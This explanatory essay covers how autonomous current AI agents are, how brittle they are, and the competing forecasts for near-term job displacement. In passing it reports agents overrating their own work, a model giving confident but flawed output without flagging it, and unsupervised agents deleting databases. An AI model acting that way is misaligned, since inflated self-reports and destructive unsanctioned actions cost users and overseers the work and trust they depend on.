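# How autonomous current AI systems are, and what their brittleness means for jobs in the near term

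## What autonomy, brittleness and displacement mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some kinds of work from start to finish without a person directing each step. How much work they can do this way, and how reliably, affects how soon people will lose jobs to them. Robotaxis carry passengers through American cities with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Yet the best AI models in 2026 still fail most of the freelance projects that testers give them. The Center for AI Safety reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that human judges rated the leading model's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis.

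The two facts concern different kinds of independence. A robotaxi repeats one type of task in areas its operator has chosen, and remote staff help when it gets stuck. The freelance projects vary widely, and the AI has to finish each one alone.

### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

A language model by itself only takes in text or images and produces a response. To have it carry out tasks, developers build an agent, which is an AI model that acts in steps with tools such as a web browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or a whole desktop. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines "agent" more broadly, as any software system that contains one or more AI models and acts within some environment, which would include a robotaxi.

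The software around the model is called a scaffold. It gives the model the instruction and a list of tools. It then carries out each action the model chooses and returns the result, until the work is finished or the budget runs out. In the Center for AI Safety's tests, one round of this might be a screenshot, then a click or some typing, then another screenshot, on a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. The testers also had a second agent criticise each piece of work before submission, because the working agents tended to overrate their own output, and the results improved. A score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with one scaffold per set of tasks, and cautions that other scaffolds could give quite different results.

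A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Some benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks, which a program can check quickly, for example by running tests on a piece of code. Others, such as the freelance projects, need a person's judgment. Answer keys can be wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

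### Autonomy on three axes

Companies and researchers use "fully autonomous" to mean different things. In October 2026, Waymo offered the public in three more cities "a fully autonomous ride" (*From the road*, 2026), meaning a ride in a car with no driver. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the research literature, describes a scale on which full autonomy means performing all tasks without oversight or control. No agent in operation meets that standard.

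Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. They treat it as a design choice, separate from capability, and describe five roles a user can have: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their example is an agent whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI. When the user is an operator, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. When the user is a consultant, the same agent, with the same model and tools, draws up the plan, carries it out and asks the user for comments.

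This definition is good for designers, but it leaves out whether the system produces usable work. An agent can run all night without approvals and produce nothing usable. For questions about jobs, a definition of autonomy has to cover how much of a task a system completes without human help, under what conditions, and who takes over when it fails.

The three axes of that definition have a precedent in robotics. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rates unmanned vehicles on the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment and independence from humans. It gives the example of a washing machine, which runs a wash cycle without human help but is not highly autonomous, because its task is simple and the inside of the drum hardly changes.

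For present-day AI, the axes are the length or difficulty of the task, the range of conditions in which the system works, and who takes over when it fails. A robotaxi, a coding agent and a customer-service bot differ greatly on these axes.

A robotaxi's task is short. Passenger rides in California averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026, according to regulator's data analysed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The car has to deal with whatever turns up on the street, but only within its operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and road types in which it may operate. Operators can shrink this domain, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in mid-2026. Nobody in the car takes over, but the car can request remote assistance, which is advice from people elsewhere. In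 California it did so about four times for every hundred rides.

A coding agent can be given long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the standard measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon means work that would take a skilled person two hours; the agent is usually several times faster when it succeeds. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, warns that its present tasks cannot give reliable figures above 16 hours. Those tasks are also self-contained, clearly specified and mostly about software, so they cover a narrower range of conditions than their length suggests. When the agent goes wrong, a programmer takes over, and how closely programmers watch varies a good deal. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises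 as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises a study in which experienced users approved fewer single steps but interrupted more often. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes the least supervised case, in which software works through a queue of tasks and the person steps in only when something fails.

A customer-service bot handles tasks that take a human a few minutes, such as issuing a refund or changing a booking. The subject matter is limited, but customers can phrase a request however they like, leave out important details, or ask for something the rules forbid. Often nobody checks the bot's answer before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues contrast this with coding assistants, whose output a person usually reviews first. If the bot refunds the wrong amount, the customer may be the first person to notice.

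So the bot has the easiest task of the three and, in many firms, the least human help. Any single ranking of the three systems would depend on how much weight each axis gets, and Huang and colleagues thought that averaging their own axes into one index would probably oversimplify. Most published evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, as *Defining AI Agents* notes, so there are far more figures on task difficulty than on how much human help the systems get.

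### Brittleness and the ways systems fail

Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail sharply when a situation differs slightly from those it handles well. AI researchers began using the word in the 1980s to describe expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules collected from specialists. These programs could do well on the subject their rules covered but give absurd answers just outside it. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 partly to fix this, by writing down the common-sense knowledge that the rules left out.

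Today's models learn from data and handle far more kinds of tasks than earlier systems, but the term "brittleness" is still in use. A broader term, "reliability", means how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats the same or similar tasks. Four kinds of failure matter most for work.

The plainest form of brittleness is getting different results on repeated runs of the same task. METR gave an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% time horizon. The agent always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. An average success rate doesn't show this pattern, so Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and scored each one as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half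 the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. Because an agent that fails every time also scores 1, accuracy needs a separate figure.

Repetition also explains how two testers can describe the same agent in opposite terms. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others, someone who can pick out the best of five attempts has a 99.97% chance of getting at least one success. An airline that has to get every refund right has about a 33% chance of getting five out of five.

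Sensitivity to small changes in the input is a separate weakness. A system that handles a customer's "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan" is brittle in the everyday sense. The change can also come from the software the agent uses, as when a database returns its columns in another order or writes dates in another format. Rabanser and colleagues measure sensitivity to such changes by dividing the success rate after the change by the rate before it, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% when testers reword its instructions scores 0.75.

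Distribution shift is a larger difference, between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. A driving system trained on dry streets, for example, faces distribution shift when it first snows. A system generalises when it succeeds at tasks or in conditions unlike those in its training. There is no sharp line between distribution shift and small changes in input, and because AI companies seldom publish their training data, outside testers can rarely be certain that a task is new to a model. Distribution shift can also develop gradually after a system is deployed. Firms replace databases and update their tools, so an agent that passed its tests in spring may fail in autumn even though nobody has changed the agent itself.

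The hardest failure to manage is confident error, where the system is wrong and gives no sign of it. One of the freelance projects called for a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A client would have had to open the 3D model to discover this. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes a subtler case in which one of Anthropic's newest models built a website about a literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model wrote confident readings of the poems without taking into account what Auden had said about them, and did not identify the problem until Mollick raised it.

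Testers check for confident error by asking an agent how sure it is and comparing the answer with the outcome. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. But if it reports 80% on every one of a hundred tasks and fails twenty, it is perfectly calibrated and its user still can't tell which twenty to check. The user also needs discrimination, meaning that the agent reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

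Jaggedness, which people often confuse with brittleness, is the uneven profile of a system that beats experts at some tasks and fails at others they find easy. It shows up when you compare different tasks, whereas brittleness shows up when one task changes slightly. On the freelance projects, current models finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which skilled professionals do quickly. Their success rate did not fall on projects that took people longer. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a horizon measured on software is a poor guide to work in general.

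### Tasks, jobs and displacement

An airline's customer-service representative confirms callers' identities, looks up bookings, changes or cancels them, works out refunds, explains the fare rules and turns down requests that break them. The same person also calms stranded families, decides when a case deserves an exception, follows up with the baggage department, trains new colleagues and tells a manager when the website is showing the wrong price.

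A system automates a task when it does that task without a person, as when a bot handles a simple refund from first message to payment. It automates a job when it does every task in the job, including those that nobody wrote into the job description. High benchmark scores do not establish that a system has automated a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of digital work and judged their tasks too self-contained to indicate the automation of whole professions. Mollick points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

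Displacement is the loss of jobs or working hours because a system does the work. It can happen even when no whole job is automated. Suppose a call centre employs 100 representatives, who spend 30% of their time on simple refunds. A bot that takes over all the refunds frees as many hours as 30 representatives work, though it does only one of their tasks. The company might dismiss 30 representatives, leave posts empty as people quit, or cut everyone's hours. All three count as displacement, although only the first involves firing anyone. The company might instead keep all its staff on the same hours and answer the phone faster, in which case it has automated a task without displacing anyone. Even a system that can do an entire job may displace no one if customers, regulators or the employer still insist on a person.

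That definition requires a causal link. Call centres also lose staff when demand falls or when a company moves the work abroad, so a drop in employment after a company introduces a bot does not by itself show that the bot caused it.

Two questions remain open. How much do AI systems now do alone, taking into account the length of the task, the range of conditions and the people standing by? Do their failures slow job losses, or can employers cut staff despite them?

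## The case that unreliability will keep displacement slow

Sceptics of rapid job loss answer that the failures do slow it, because an employer who hands work to an unreliable system has to keep people on to catch and repair its mistakes. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Benchmarks favour clean tasks, so scores overstate what a system can do at work.
2. Real work contains many rare situations. AI systems handle these badly, and some of the errors are expensive.
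3. Most jobs depend on context that nobody has written down and on learning along the way, and current models are weak at both.
4. Even when a tool works, organisations take years to rearrange themselves around it.

Proponents conclude that AI will take over tasks quickly but whole jobs slowly, over decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defend all four premises and rely most on the fourth. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is best known for arguing the second. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for the third in 2025 but has since moved his forecasts earlier. Someone who expects reliable agents next year could reject the first three premises and still expect slow displacement, but for a reason other than brittleness.

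### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish the invention of methods, such as large language models, from innovation, which turns methods into products, and from adoption, when people and firms start using the products. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits adoption into two stages and lists what slows each one.

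| Stage | Example | What slows it | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | An AI code editor | The last stretch from demonstration to product; the gap between capability and reliability | Uplift studies (people with the tool against people without it) |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Learning curves; safety | Surveys |
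| Adaptation | Extremely personalised software | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Economic indicators |

A higher benchmark score is progress only in the first row. The later stages also hold back the earlier ones. Narayanan argues that models have already learned what they can from the internet, so they now have to learn by doing, which they can do only where people use them. In dangerous work, safety limits how much they can be used. A driverless car encounters unusual situations by driving, but its operator can add cars and streets only as fast as it can do so safely. Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving truck on roads in 1986, but a commercial service took decades more.

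In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote from July, Narayanan (2026) restated the framework with the condition that it holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improving AI, breaks the pattern. Even then, Narayanan expects no sudden loss of jobs, because much of what holds progress back lies outside the laboratory. New medical treatments, for example, would still need clinical trials that take 10 to 15 years.

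Narayanan also concedes in the keynote that today's models are already capable enough to transform the economy. He sees the remaining barriers as reliability, the work of connecting models to existing systems, professional knowledge that models have no access to, and regulation. He expects firms and governments to remove these barriers gradually over a couple of decades, and doesn't think any single model release will remove them. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published in November 2026, repeats that human and organisational change limits the pace of this transformation more than capabilities do.

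### Clean tasks and rare situations

Narayanan's usual example of a misleading benchmark is the bar exam. AI can pass it, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Other benchmarks have a similar problem because their tasks need a fixed description, all the necessary materials and a result that someone can score, so they leave out work that lacks these features. Critics often make the same point about METR's time horizon. If this is right, systems with high scores should do much worse on projects from paying clients, and the gap should persist as scores rise.

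Rare situations matter because there are many kinds of them. Suppose a job has a thousand possible unusual situations, and each occurs once in ten thousand shifts. A worker will meet one about every ten shifts, and experience with the other 999 may not help. Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with the example of driverless cars, which unusual situations on the road delayed for years.

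Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks, the technology behind today's models, do well on cases like those in their training and badly on others, which is a reason to expect failures in just these situations. In an early demonstration, Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. Given an odd number, the network still produced a final 0, although a person would have seen at once that the rule was to repeat the input. If Marcus is right, more training data will make more cases familiar but won't fix the weakness. Researchers who are far from sceptical about AI partly agree. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

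However, poor generalisation matters little to an employer if developers can collect examples of nearly everything an insurance clerk will encounter. Marcus's argument applies to jobs only if new situations keep arising at work faster than developers can train models to handle them. Relevant evidence includes tests on tasks that are new to the models and the record of robotaxis in new cities and weather.

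Narayanan offers employers a rule: for now, an agent can have only two of three properties, which are being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without a person. A coding agent can be general-purpose and do high-stakes work if a programmer reviews every change. A robotaxi does high-stakes work without a person, but it only drives. The rule follows from agents' inconsistency, because when an employer cannot tell in advance which tasks an agent will fail, somebody has to check them all. Narayanan therefore expects agents that collaborate with people to do better, for the time being, than agents meant to replace them. A general-purpose agent that did high-stakes work unchecked, with few serious errors, would disprove the rule.

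### Context and learning on the job

In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor applied the third premise to programmers in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, which has the same name as the original essay. They divide software work into three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it, maintaining it and answering for it. They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, but the outer two require a deep understanding of the code, the business and the customers. When AI becomes good enough to take over a decision, every competitor can delegate it too, so the valuable human decisions move to harder questions.

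In the keynote, Narayanan puts the middle layer at perhaps a third of the original job. If that third took no time, the same team could produce one and a half times as much, far less than the tenfold gain people sometimes infer from how fast AI writes code.

Yet a third of the hours is a large share, and an employer could cut staff to match, as in the call centre described earlier. The layers protect employment only if the outer two grow or if customers buy more of the product, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect both. Mechanised farming cut the number of farmers, they argue, because people can eat only so much, whereas nobody has found a limit to the demand for software. Growing demand is plausible for software but less so for payroll, which a company has to run only once a month however cheap it becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the three layers to describe most knowledge work, but their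 optimism about jobs depends on demand, which varies by occupation.

Narayanan has since distinguished more sharply between human and machine work, in an interview quoted in Kling (2026), *AI Links, 7/18/2026*. He expects AI to do any task that someone can specify precisely, and people to keep the "interstitial tasks", where part of the work is figuring out what needs doing next.

The other half of the premise is that models learn little on the job. A new employee picks up a firm's habits, exceptions and personalities within months. A model's training ordinarily stays fixed while it works, so it relies on the notes and instructions its scaffold supplies. In June 2025, Patel called continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience, "a huge bottleneck". In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that AI companies were paying an entire supply chain of firms to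 build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel reasoned that this approach would be doomed if models were close to learning as people do, since they could pick up such skills at work.

Evidence could count against the premise by showing that an agent gets steadily better at one firm's work after months there, or that the part of most jobs that nobody can specify is small.

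### Organisations that change slowly

Narayanan illustrates the last premise with the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else in the building, which gained them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the flow of work, which took decades. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the original essay: "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change."

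A firm that adopts AI agents has to connect them to its databases, decide who answers for their mistakes, rewrite procedures and retrain staff. Meanwhile, it has reasons to keep its employees. Layoffs require severance pay, hurt morale and remove the people who know the business well enough to direct the agents. A firm can also shrink within a few years by not replacing people who leave. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect any effect of AI on employment to appear as slower hiring, which makes hiring figures a better test of their view than layoff announcements. In software, programmers adopted agents unusually fast and few regulations stand in the way. If displacement is slow even there, they argue, most other professions should be safer still.

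Part of this premise is a proposal. Narayanan and Kapoor want law, liability and professional norms to keep people accountable for AI's work even if the technical obstacles disappear, and they call their whole thesis a description, a prediction and a prescription. The obvious objection is that supervision costs money, so firms will be tempted to drop it. They reply that stories of unsupervised agents deleting databases spread because such carelessness is unusual, and that other firms become more cautious after each one. This reply depends on poorly supervised use being rare, and they admit that nobody has good data on how common it is.

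### What progress has overtaken

Some earlier sceptical claims have failed. In 2022 Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and models have since gone from writing short pieces of code to finishing programming tasks that take skilled people many hours. In June 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor made a more careful prediction, that scaling (improving models by making them larger) "will run out", without saying when.

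The belief that agents get lost on long tasks has also become harder to defend. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published a critique in *AI as Normal Technology* of Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916. They faulted Google for withholding the prompt, code and logs, but accepted that there was mounting evidence of agents working on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods, with little or no human help, without getting stuck.

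A third claim held up for only a few months. In the July keynote, Narayanan said language models were "nowhere close" to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. By the end of the year, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Patel now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) cited the speed of the progress in mathematics as a major reason for this change of mind.

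Narayanan's distinction between verifiable tasks and the rest has held up better, since a computer can check a proof but not whether a manager made the right exception for a stranded family. In the version of the case that survives, capabilities keep growing, perhaps very fast, but unfamiliar situations, unwritten context and slow organisations still delay job losses. New benchmark records can no longer refute this version, but a sharp fall in hiring at firms that have adopted agents would be strong evidence against it.

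### The long forecasts

Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, with a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave both estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel hosted in November 2026. Erdil does not oppose automation, and was launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, with Tamay Besiroglu when Patel interviewed them some time earlier. The first part of that interview was headed "AGI will take another 3 decades", using the abbreviation for artificial general intelligence, a term with many definitions.

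The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one of the most exact definitions of AGI. Its survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May, counted a system as AGI only if it was commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The system also had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The question was when most of the survey's panellists would agree that such a system existed.

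The median expert gave an 80% probability that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave the same probability and a median date of 2047. Assuming it happens this century, the experts' dates were widely spread, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, their median views imply about a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and even odds only after 2050.

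These dates are weaker evidence for slow displacement than they seem. A system that did the work of most bookkeepers, translators and call-centre staff could displace millions of people without meeting the definition, which requires excelling in every occupation. A system could also meet the definition years before many firms used it.

On a nearer question, the panel's forecasts soon looked too low. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

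## The case that displacement is close despite the errors

People who think displacement is close expect AI to keep outpacing forecasts, as it did in METR's May result. They argue that the measured abilities of AI agents are rising steeply, and that weaknesses critics called lasting have often disappeared within a year or two. Firms can reduce the remaining errors by paying for retries, for a second agent to criticise the work, or for a person to check it. An employer can also benefit from a system that is worse than a good worker if it is cheap enough to make up for its mistakes. If all of this holds, firms could cut staff well before agents become reliable.

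Different people defend different steps of this argument. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, rely on the trend. Patel now makes the argument about disappearing weaknesses. The Center for AI Safety showed how a bigger budget can buy better work, though it aimed to measure agents, not to forecast layoffs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described the choice AI gives employers and issued the most prominent warnings about jobs.

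### A steep trend

A speaker at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines made the simplest version of the trend argument in 2025, in *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*. Time horizons were doubling about every seven months, so the speaker calculated that by early 2027 a model would have an even chance of completing a full day's intellectual work. The trend has since become steeper. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time at four to four and a half months. A four-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by eight in a year, compared with about 3.3 for a seven-month one.

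A longer time horizon doesn't show when a firm could do without programmers, so the AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder". By its definition, this arrives when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

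Kokotajlo's median estimate of present uplift, for example, was 2, meaning that programmers work twice as fast with AI, and he thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The model assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially, so it has to double about 4.25 times to rise from 1 to 19. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, until May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff imply a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. The forecasters concede that employees probably overestimate their own speed-up, but a constant bias would not explain why the reported figure keeps rising.

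The group combined several methods, and its median dates for an automated coder moved earlier during the year:

| Forecaster | Start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

The August dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and they are very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo's April revision was also partly a matter of judgment. He was impressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one.

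The group went much further in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The group's views changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI.

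Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil put it at 20%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference.

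The AI Futures Project's record is a reason for some caution about its dates. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. In November they estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by more than their scenario had predicted for that date. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large. Their forecasts changed this much in three months, so they could change back.

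Their definitions also describe what a company would do if it had to choose between its engineers and its AI. A company that would give up its engineers first might still keep both, because together they produce more. The trend matters for jobs only if scores keep rising at this rate and the gains carry over to paid work. Later evidence can show whether both happen.

### Weaknesses that disappeared

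Patel has shortened his timeline more than most. In 2025 he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, according to the Limitless Podcast. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expects AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly come as early as 2027.

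Patel changed his mind largely because of mathematics, where models had overcome one weakness after another. By his account, they could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any high-school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the autumn of 2026 an AI had solved, in 88 hours, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel had once asked Amodei why models that knew so much could not make discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields, and two years later they were doing so in mathematics.

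The argument needs several more steps to get from mathematics to office jobs. Patel argues that much AI research resembles the mathematics that AI is good at, because researchers can try a change and measure whether it makes training more efficient. AI could therefore take over the research and make several years' progress in one. The resulting models would also be better at other work, because learning methods tend to be general. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it is also good at generating images.

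The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either, and that AI companies care more about results than about new theory.

This argument doesn't imply that current models can replace office workers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, Patel called that idea "totally wrong" and said that AI was still worse than people at almost everything. He gave the example that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. He still thinks that models' poor ability to learn makes them less productive, but he has changed his view of how long this will last.

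The history of benchmarks fits the pattern. According to the CBMM talk, AI took until 2015 to reach human level on benchmarks from 1998, and has matched people on newer ones faster and faster. But a list of weaknesses AI has overcome leaves out those that remain, including difficulty learning on the job, confident errors, and trouble with the rare situations that delayed driverless cars for decades. Patel's examples also come from a field where answers are unusually easy to check. The premise is plausible for weaknesses that developers can turn into verifiable tasks and less certain for the rest. If it holds more widely, each new generation of models should do clearly better on unfamiliar tasks and give more consistent results on repeated runs.

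### Paying for fewer errors

Suppose an agent gets a task right 80% of the time, and a checker catches nine out of ten bad results and never rejects a good one. Out of 100 attempts, 82 pass the check, and two of those are bad. If the agent tries again after every rejection, the error rate falls from 20% to about 2.4%, and the firm pays for only about 1.2 attempts per task, plus the checking.

The Center for AI Safety's tests used a similar loop, in which the first agent revised its work until the critic agent accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, the most expensive model. The testers found that spending more on the loop produced better work.

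The arithmetic above assumes that retries are independent, but often they aren't. Agents fail some tasks on every attempt, as METR found with GPT-5, and retrying those tasks only adds cost. AI critics also tend to share the weaknesses of the agents they check. For example, an AI that cannot operate 3D software properly will not notice that a beautiful picture was made from a crude 3D model.

Checking an agent's work can take much less time than doing it, so firms may need fewer staff even if, as sceptics point out, they still need human checkers. If checking takes a quarter of the time, and people redo the 20% of tasks that the agent gets wrong, 45 people can produce what took 100. The saving disappears where a reviewer has to reconstruct the whole analysis to find a mistake. Whether firms can cut staff therefore depends on how long checking takes in each occupation and how many errors people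 miss, both of which researchers can measure.

The last premise is that employers will accept a system that makes mistakes if it is cheap enough. Economists use the term "so-so automation" for technology that is just good enough to replace workers but raises productivity little. At a press briefing in May 2026, Amodei said that companies can do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources, which "requires creativity" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). An employer who chooses to save money can tolerate mistakes that cost less than the wages saved. Firms' staffing decisions will test this premise, especially if they cut workers and later have to hire them back.

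### Good enough, or just cheap enough

These arguments support two worries that people often treat as one. One is that AI will soon be good enough to replace people, as Patel and the AI Futures Project expect. The other is that firms will replace people with AI that is not good enough, perhaps because a manager was impressed by a demonstration or needs to cut costs this year.

Unreliability delays job losses only if firms wait for systems that do the work well. In that case, customers get work at least as good as before. If firms replace people with unreliable systems anyway, workers lose their jobs and customers get worse service, at least until complaints persuade the firms to hire people again. A flattening trend would weaken the case that good systems are close, but it would not stop firms from using bad ones.

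Predictions can also cause job losses. A manager who reads that AI will soon do all entry-level work may stop hiring graduates now, whatever current agents can do. A fall in hiring is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The quality of the work afterwards would help show whether the systems were ready.

### Amodei's warnings

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. He wanted AI companies and governments to stop "sugar-coating" the danger (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025).

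Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. He explained why labour markets might not recover from AI as they had from earlier technologies.

By the May 2026 briefing, Amodei's tone was more hopeful. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines increased coal consumption. If AI does 90% of a job, Amodei said, people can spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. That saves every job only if customers want ten times as much. If they want three times as much, the firm needs 30% of its staff. Amodei also said that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption". Lichtenberg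 suggested that Amodei had either changed his mind because of the evidence or found the old message too politically damaging.

In June the warning became more conditional. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote of a "decent possibility" of significant, lasting job loss. He gave two reasons why employment might not recover as it usually does. AI can substitute for human thinking in general, so people who lose one kind of office work may find that AI also does the next. It may also change the economy too fast for new jobs to appear. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), released with the essay, conceded that the company could not say how much displacement to expect.

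Amodei's company, Anthropic, has given differing accounts of AI's effect on jobs. In July its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that the company saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. Yet in September Anthropic published three scenarios for American jobs, which Jassem (2026) covered in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*. Both McCrory and Amodei could be right, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei the next few years.

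### Faster adoption than electricity

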